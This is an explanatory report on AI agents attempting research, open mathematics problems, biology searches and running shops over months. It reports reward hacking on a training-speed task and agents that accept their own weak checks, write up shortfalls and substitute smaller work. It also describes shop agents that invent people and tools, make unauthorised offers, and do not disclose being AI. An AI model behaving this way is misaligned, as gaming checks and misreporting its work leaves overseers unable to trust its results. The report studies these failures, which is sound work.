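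A better scaffold might have helped. An expert cited in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Nature*, thinks a scaffold with tighter constraints would solve some of the problems. Before the runs, eleven of the twelve collaborators thought that if the agent failed to reach even a moderate standard, a stronger scaffold would or might make up for it. The team had already added instructions to prevent the faults it saw in its trials. It then asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, but the model made sweeping changes based on a single run and didn't fix the underlying problems. OpenClaw had also been good enough for Kapoor and colleagues to build the earlier iPhone app with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The team couldn't test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had restricted the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

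The core team's expectations could have affected the study at every stage, from the choice of questions to the reading of the logs. Some members are known for arguing that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves into a runaway superintelligence soon. They disclose this, and they recruited co-authors with other views. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add that they would like "adversarial collaborators" in the core team for future tests. A collaborator who expects agents to succeed would have a strong reason to look for a scaffold or prompt that works.

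### Research with a score to improve

Agents have done much better when researchers gave them a number to improve, as in autoresearch. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* cites one such experiment, in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues at Anthropic set agents to work in parallel on improving weak-to-strong training. In this method, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, which helps researchers study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents' score was the stronger model's performance, and they beat human researchers in a limited comparison.

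Two experiments on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one, come closer to a direct contrast. In PostTrainBench, agents train small models to do well on fixed question-answering tests within a time limit. The tests define success, so a poor choice of training data lowers the score. AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together, gave its agents a similar job without such a clear target. Shoshannah Tekofsky calls the model they trained "A Barking Simpleton" in the title of a report on the experiment. Poor choice of data was one of the agents' main failures, as it was in both shadow evaluations.

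Agents still have difficulties on tasks with a score. On PostTrainBench, testers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task of training an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.8, the model in both graded shadow runs, could improve on the best existing program, which took 1.98 seconds on one GPU. According to the post, Claude Fable 5 set a record but also engaged in "specification gaming", another name for reward hacking.

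The TabPFN question could almost be scored, since anyone can measure how often an alarm is right. The agent measured this on data it had altered itself, but the alarm was right far less often on real data. A benchmark designer would have chosen the datasets in advance, whereas here the agent had to choose them as part of the research, and it chose badly. A useful follow-up would be to give an agent the same question and a varied set of real datasets on which to test its alarm. If it then found a good method, the choice of datasets would have been the main obstacle. The shortage of ideas would be the better explanation if it still gave up after six signals.

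Giving the agent human guidance is another way to separate the causes. In Papailiopoulos's neural-network experiment, Claude Code succeeded only with guidance. In the shadow evaluations, people helped with the deadline and the prose but never with the direction of the research. A researcher could supply judgement without supplying an idea by reading the AI referee's comments and telling the agent only which one was fatal.

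How much these weaknesses matter for the speed of AI research depends on how much of the work lacks a score. Kapoor and Narayanan appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If agents make a fraction f of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If tasks that take up half of research time go 100 times as fast, research as a whole goes just under twice as fast. If those tasks take up 95% of the time, it goes about 17 times as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a small overall gain if many bottlenecks remain, but the shadow evaluations don't measure what share of research time can be sped up, or show whether laboratories could make rapid progress mainly by improving scores.

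### Newer models on fifteen scientific problems

The team planned to repeat the shadow evaluations with more papers, better scaffolds and newer models, including Claude Opus 5. A separate test by Epoch AI, InnovationEval, is consistent with the first results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on similar work in the natural and computational sciences. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and listed what a good attempt at each would have to achieve. Some follow-ups had a score to improve, but about half were exploratory, such as finding where a theory of plasma behaviour breaks down. Nine agents each attempted all 15 with no time limit. When an agent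 stopped before finishing, the researchers restarted it, up to five times.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing every check for honesty and accuracy, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol and four for Claude Opus 5.5. No paper from the other six agents passed every check. A paper failed if it missed a single item, and 128 papers lacked some required file or record. With a threshold of 90%, four of GPT-6 Astra's papers reached the scientists' standard for success, as did three each from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also graded all the papers, including its own, so its lead needs confirmation from another judge, though favouritism would not explain why its own papers failed too.

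Kirgis and his co-authors praised Claude Opus 4.8's honesty in the shadow evaluations, but all 15 of its papers failed the integrity checks by Lee and colleagues. These results seem to conflict because the studies checked for different things. The shadow team searched for attempts to hide or misrepresent results, whereas Lee's team also failed a paper if its description didn't match its code. An agent can be candid about a disappointing result and still describe its method wrongly. Nguyen found a similar fault in the TabPFN paper, whose main text and appendix gave incompatible accounts of how the alarm worked.

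Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts, drawn at random from 105 submissions, to see what had gone wrong. In 58, the agent was too easily satisfied by its own checks. In 34, it recognised a shortfall but wrote it up instead of trying to fix it, much as the Claude agents had done with their referees' criticism. In 21, it replaced the required work with something smaller. They report that the sample covered all nine agents, but an average of about seven attempts per agent is too few to show whether the newest models fail differently.

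In one of these attempts, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments at two settings but left four experiments out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but copied the list of experiments from the launcher instead of the plan. The check showed 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent trusted that result in its later reviews.

Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that checking works better when it includes rerunning the code. In this much larger experiment, 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies, sharing their code and reviewing one another's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Maier concludes that the experiment supports, with qualifications, a common view among researchers that agents are better at finding mistakes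 than new ideas. Most of the studies concerned small language models, where running the code could settle a disputed result.

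## Attempts on unsolved problems in mathematics and science

Mathematics allows a stricter check than rerunning code, because each step of a proof either follows from earlier ones or doesn't. It also has many unsolved problems, so researchers can give an agent a task with an unknown answer and still find out whether it succeeded.

Many of these questions come from Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who was as famous for posing problems as for solving them. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists more than 1,200 of Erdős's problems on his website, erdosproblems.com, and in August 2026 he counted 652 as unsolved.

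### Sixty-eight open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark that Epoch AI built from 68 of these open conjectures. Bloom picked the ones he thought were hardest and most interesting. He included only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

The agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small trusted program checks every step. A second program checks that the agent proved the exact statement it was given, without adding assumptions. Each agent had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It could use algebra software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but not the internet.

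A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated Astra's costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half of Astra's. As a result, Astra's failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. The researchers later recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405.

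A difference of two successes to none, out of 68, could easily be luck. Epoch AI's further attempts with Astra make that less likely, though they don't count towards the score because they used larger budgets and varied the agent's setup.

| Problem | Question | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How large must numbers get if every selection from them has a different sum? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
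| 74 | Can a network be very close to two-colourable and still need infinitely many colours? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | At what rates can the number of links grow before a chosen pattern must appear? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

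Astra solved problem 74 every time, while each of the other four models failed on it once. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost at over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. On 56 of the other 63 problems, Astra made 172 complete attempts and none succeeded. About three attempts per problem are too few to judge any one problem, but together the 172 failures suggest that most of these problems were beyond Astra at these budgets.

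Some failures may have come from having to formalise proofs in Lean rather than from the mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. An agent in the benchmark could have a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it.

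The 3% score was also soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many by an unreleased OpenAI model.

### Counting friendships in two ways

Problem 548 is the easiest of the five to explain. It concerns trees, which are connected patterns without loops. There are only two trees on four people: a chain in which each person is friends with the next, and a pattern in which one person is friends with the other three. If nine people form three separate trios of mutual friends, there are nine friendships and neither tree appears. Any ten friendships among nine people must contain both trees.

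In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that if n people have more than (k − 2)n/2 friendships among them, the group contains every tree on k people. This is easy to prove with twice as many friendships. Mathematicians also proved many special cases, but the full conjecture stayed open.

Astra's proof counts one quantity in two ways. Line the people up in every possible order, and each time count the friends of whoever stands first. There are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and each person stands first in (n − 1)! of them. If there are m friendships, each counts once for both friends, so the total is

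2m × (n − 1)!

The second count uses induction, a method that establishes the simplest case and then extends it step by step. It shows that if some tree on k people is missing from the group, the total can't exceed (k − 2) × n!. Putting the two together gives

2m × (n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2) × n!, and so m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

A group with more friendships than that limit must contain every tree on k people. With n = 9 and k = 4, the limit is nine friendships, which is the number in the three trios.

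Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant", but mathematicians had missed it for 64 years, and Astra missed it in two of its three attempts.

### New arguments and forgotten papers

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". He had marked problems "open" when he personally didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed rather than producing new solutions.

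Finding those papers was useful, and Terence Tao saw literature searches as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics at the time. But a search tests whether a model can recognise an answer, which is a different ability from producing one.

In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss, Tao described degrees of overlap between AI solutions and earlier work. At one extreme the model repeats a published solution, and towards the other it combines known techniques in a way that can count as legitimate research. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known methods. He makes an exception for three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, and calls their solution a watershed.

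Mathematicians have studied most of the 68 benchmark problems for decades, so a forgotten solution is much less likely than for the ten problems in 2025. Astra also produced three distinct proofs of problem 126, which would be odd if it were recalling one old paper. It is still uncertain how much of the five solutions is new. Adamczewski and Bloom say that mathematicians haven't properly worked through them, and that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to an existing method.

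### Unpublished problems with known answers

First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, avoids forgotten literature in another way. Its contributors supply problems they have solved in their own research but never published. Every problem therefore has a solution, whereas an Erdős conjecture might conceivably be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms.

For the first round, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems online and gave companies and the public a week to solve them. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the models together solved at least six. Some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much mathematicians had helped.

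*Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempts at all ten problems, but the company had to revise its claims. After expert feedback, it said that at least five of its proofs were likely correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Experts had found an error in another proof that OpenAI had been confident about. OpenAI's researchers had sometimes prompted the model to refine or clarify its reasoning.

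In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty experts reviewed 39 proofs without knowing which system had written them, with two or three reviewers per proof. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got six or seven basically right, and Nature judged that the systems fell short of top mathematicians. The results came out on 10 June, almost three months before GPT-6 Astra's release, so they provide little evidence about the best models at the end of the year.

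### Four thousand problems and 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents them as new results on open problems in many fields. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the families and special cases for another 27%. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000.

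In October OpenAI also said how many problems it had posed, which was about 4,000. The 372 families represent roughly 9% of these, and the claimed full solutions alone about 6%. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had implied a rate of 45%. When OpenAI announced ten other results in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that it hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

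Both percentages only approximate the model's success rate. OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems, and some of the published solutions may be wrong. Still, someone who saw only the manuscripts wouldn't know that the model had made more than 3,600 other attempts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too. With that list, mathematicians could see whether the failures cluster in certain fields or kinds of question.

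Smaller projects that report every attempt also show low success rates. Adamczewski and Bloom describe one in which George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in one public Lean collection. The agent settled nine, or 2.5%. Some of these were only parts or variants of a problem, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of the original problems.

### What readers found in the manuscripts

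OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. The company revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. But this sign error affected three papers at once, whereas a person usually publishes one faulty paper at a time.

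About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Sutherland was mainly worried about the rest. He expected most of them to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

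Many were also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era.

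Reviewing these manuscripts as closely as in the second First Proof round would require at least 1,444 reports. Lean can remove much of that work, but it checks only that the formal proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for these manuscripts.

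### The Navier–Stokes proof and its translation

A second mismatch can arise between the Lean proof and the accompanying paper. This happened with OpenAI's most famous result, which the company announced on 8 September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under these equations. OpenAI claimed that it can, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time.

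International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean. OpenAI started after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a related problem. The two alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. People already expected the Navier-Stokes problem to be solved soon, and Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, said everyone agreed it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

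Mathematicians interviewed by NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

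A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they don't correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean check doesn't show that the paper's proof, which mathematicians have been trying to learn from, is correct.

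Outsiders can check some later claims more easily than others. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved part of another Millennium problem, on the mathematical basis of Yang–Mills theory in physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered it. The October manuscripts include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, said this proof was still unchecked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the proof had made his work easier, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

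The same summary reports that in November Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Researchers reportedly verified the proof within about a week, but the summary does not identify them or their method, so the verification needs better documentation before anyone relies on it.

### An enzyme system and four years of unpublished work

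No software can check a biological discovery the way Lean checks a proof. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to 20.

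One agent found a row of short repeated sequences beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic called the system ART. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, the company said its scientists had given only high-level direction and carried out the laboratory experiments.

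Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year earlier but had not yet published. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he had used Anthropic's models for the previous three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript about the enzymes. He also said his group had analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic said its agents had found on their own.

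Mestre feared that Anthropic had trained later models on his material. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that the company knew of no earlier published description of the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that Anthropic had acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and that its own claim was to have recognised the pattern of repeats beside it.

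Both sides could be telling the truth. The Copenhagen group may have found the system first, and Claude may have found it again from the DNA databases without help from Mestre's drafts. Searching the published literature can't settle this, because the earlier work was unpublished. One control would be to repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded anything, but the uploads go back three years, and models that old may be too weak for the job. Anthropic could instead release the exact prompts and the agents' logs, and let outsiders examine whether the drafts entered the training data.

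Even if nobody disputed the credit, it would be unclear how much the agents had discovered, because nobody knows what ART does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they didn't demonstrate gene editing. The agents took hours to do a search that might take an expert weeks or months, and produced a lead that people now have to test in a laboratory.

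### Unknown answers and unasked questions

The mathematical results show that agents can sometimes solve problems nobody has solved before. No one had proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture before an agent did, and Lean would have rejected the proof if it had a gap. Neither novelty nor the lack of a check can explain why Astra solved five of Bloom's 68 problems and not the rest, since all of them were open and had the same check. The remaining possible explanations are the difficulty of the mathematics, the budget and the work of formalising a proof.

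It may still be true that agents can combine known techniques but fail when a problem requires a new one. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College made a related point when she called the reported Riemann proof in large part a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people had built. But people's proofs rely on those structures too. To test the weaker claim about agents, mathematicians would have to say in advance which problems need a new technique. Bloom's selection of 68 problems is only a rough attempt at that. He thought their solutions would very probably contain important new ideas, but admitted that some might turn out to be simple.

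None of the benchmarks tests whether an agent can choose a worthwhile problem, though the agents in the AI research trials partly had to do so. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statements to prove is often much harder than proving them. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that OpenAI's model had itself posed some of the questions in the October manuscripts. Those questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine on this point, and it had released the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

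## Shops, games and office tasks run over days or months

The agents that attempted Bloom's 68 problems had at most 72 hours and did not interact with anyone while they worked. An agent that runs a shop has to deal with customers, suppliers and the results of its own earlier decisions for as long as the shop stays open. In the spring of 2025, an Anthropic employee asked the company's shop agent why it gave staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would drop discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, which a test that ended at the announcement would have missed.

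### A shop in an office refrigerator

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that the company ran for about a month in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It was instructed to make a profit and keep its balance above zero. The shop's full history would not have fit in the context window, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes on things like cash flow. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

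Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and it refused requests for harmful substances. But it made several expensive mistakes without pressure from customers. When somebody offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a refrigerator where staff could get the same drink free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. An employee's joke about tungsten cubes started a trend for metal cubes, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

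Customers also talked Claudius into losing money by issuing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to a lack of good tools and careful prompts, and speculated that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to agree.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded an imaginary meeting with security at which it had learned that the whole affair was an April Fool's joke. After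 that it went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode, but it shows a weakness of using notes as a substitute for memory, because an agent can store something it made up as easily as a fact and read it back later.

### Half a million dollars of happy-hour orders

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in.

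One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1 and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also offered one customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked for $50,000 of credit at the same rate, and the agent agreed. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying, so the shop owed him $49,000 in goods without having received any money.

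Somebody then asked whether the happy hour was financially viable. The agent sent Andon Labs an urgent alert that put the cost of the orders at about $493,345, against $40 in revenue, and later cancelled the orders. It still counted the $1,000 as new cash in the alert, but it could do most of the calculation once a person had raised the question. A programming agent that makes a mistake this large usually gets an error message, whereas a customer who buys a Cybertruck for $1 has no reason to report the mistake. Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal helped counteract the stream of exploitative requests.

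OpenAI's models had related problems. GPT-5 told Andon Labs that it filled Amazon shopping carts with a special tool. When a staff member doubted this, it invented a name and a list of inputs for the tool. The smaller gpt-oss-20b claimed that a pricing team reviewed its decisions, and named four members who did not exist. Andon Labs says that in practically all the deception it found, an agent made something up to please a customer. It also admits that deception is hard to tell from forgetfulness.

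### Profits among colleagues, losses among reporters

The second phase went much better, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, look up prices in a web browser, keep records on customers and take payment before placing an order. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

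One of the most effective changes, according to Anthropic, was a simple procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but both became realistic.

A second agent, acting as chief executive under the name Seymour Cash, helped less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic points out that they ran on the same underlying model and so had many of the same blind spots. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a separate job.

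People would have made some of the remaining errors too. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague mentioned a 1958 American law that bans trading in onion futures, which few shopkeepers would have known about. But Claudius handled shoplifting worse than most shopkeepers would have. It proposed sending unidentified thieves a demand for payment, then tried to hire the person who had reported them to work as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum wage.

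Claudius also remained easy to deceive. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed that everyone in his part of the organisation supported "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. Somebody then suggested "Big Mihir" instead, after a colleague, and Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive.

By the time the shop became profitable, its model, tools, procedures and prompts had all changed. Its customers had changed too. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which makes the Wall Street Journal's trial especially informative. Anthropic let the newspaper's reporters test both setups without adding new defences against manipulation. Kapoor and colleagues report that the reporters got Claudius to give everything away. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the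 machine went bankrupt.

The reporters were trying to break the shop, so their results don't show how it would do with ordinary customers. The December profits show that Claudius could trade profitably with people who mostly wanted a snack or a T-shirt. But a shop open to the public can't choose its customers, and one person who finds a way to get free goods can tell everyone else.

### Luna's shop on Union Street

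Andon Labs next gave an agent a shop with a street entrance, Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. The agent, Luna, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had to run the shop at a profit. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on the New York Times, says the firm signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a payment card. Fortune (2026) describes the scaffold behind the firm's shops and cafés as a lead agent with subagents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

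Before the shop opened, Luna found painters and other contractors on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life, a Ukrainian site relaying a Bloomberg report. It also applied for a loan and interviewed job candidates, though it didn't always tell them it was an AI. Two sales assistants now do the physical work for $22 to $24 an hour.

Luna's business judgement was less impressive. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the firm's founders thought unlikely. The shop soon lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that it would break even at around $500 a day. If that meant sales, the estimate was too low, because rent of about $250 a day and about $180 for one assistant's eight-hour shift would leave only about $70 for stock and running the model.

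Luna kept ordering candles. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and put them on sale in the shop. Mistakes in the work schedule closed the shop for several days. Mona, an agent that manages a café for Andon Labs in Stockholm, made similar purchases. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the firm's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Nobody had tricked either agent. Unlike the staff, Mona could not see that the café had no stove and depended on someone telling it.

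In August Andon Labs dismissed one of the shop's workers on Luna's recommendation. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. It then recommended dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, one of the firm's founders, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

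TechFeed, a Japanese summary of an article in The Decoder, says that the policy called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and for dismissal if they continued. Luna had formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. TechFeed also names the model as Claude Opus 4.8, while Stan names Sonnet 4.6, so it isn't certain which model Luna was using by then.

Andon Labs' explanation that Luna forgot its own rules is plausible but incomplete. The firm's message reminded Luna of the rules and also asked for a judgement on the worker. The request alone may have been enough to prompt one, because an agent trained to be agreeable might avoid judging a worker until somebody demands it. Showing Luna the rules without asking about the worker would have helped to establish whether it had forgotten them or was reluctant to judge. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026)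 quotes the firm's caution that this was a single event.

The most recent figures are from September 2026. Slashdot quotes a reporter from the news site SFGATE who saw on the shop's screens that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Sales fell far short of the cost of running the model. The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. He had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for a soft drink called Olipop, and Luna replied that it didn't sell lollipops.

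A loss of $40,000 in five months is hard to judge. Rent for the period would be $37,500, but the published figures don't show whether it was paid from Luna's budget. Many new shops also lose money at first, and nobody has opened a similar one under a human manager for comparison.

It is also unclear how much of the shop Luna runs. One of the assistants told IEEE Spectrum, in remarks that Slashdot reproduces, that he almost feels he is the one running the shop, with an AI keeping a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because that would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. Yet he called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off. Andon Labs would benefit from a favourable verdict, since in September it began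 offering outsiders the platform that runs its businesses.

### Eighty hours in one part of a game

In a shop, customers and staff complicate any explanation of what went wrong, but a video game does not involve them. In February 2025 Anthropic began a live broadcast of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same model as the first Claudius, playing Pokémon Red. In the game, the player explores towns and caves, collects creatures and uses them in battles. Kapoor and colleagues report that the model got stuck in one level for nearly 80 hours.

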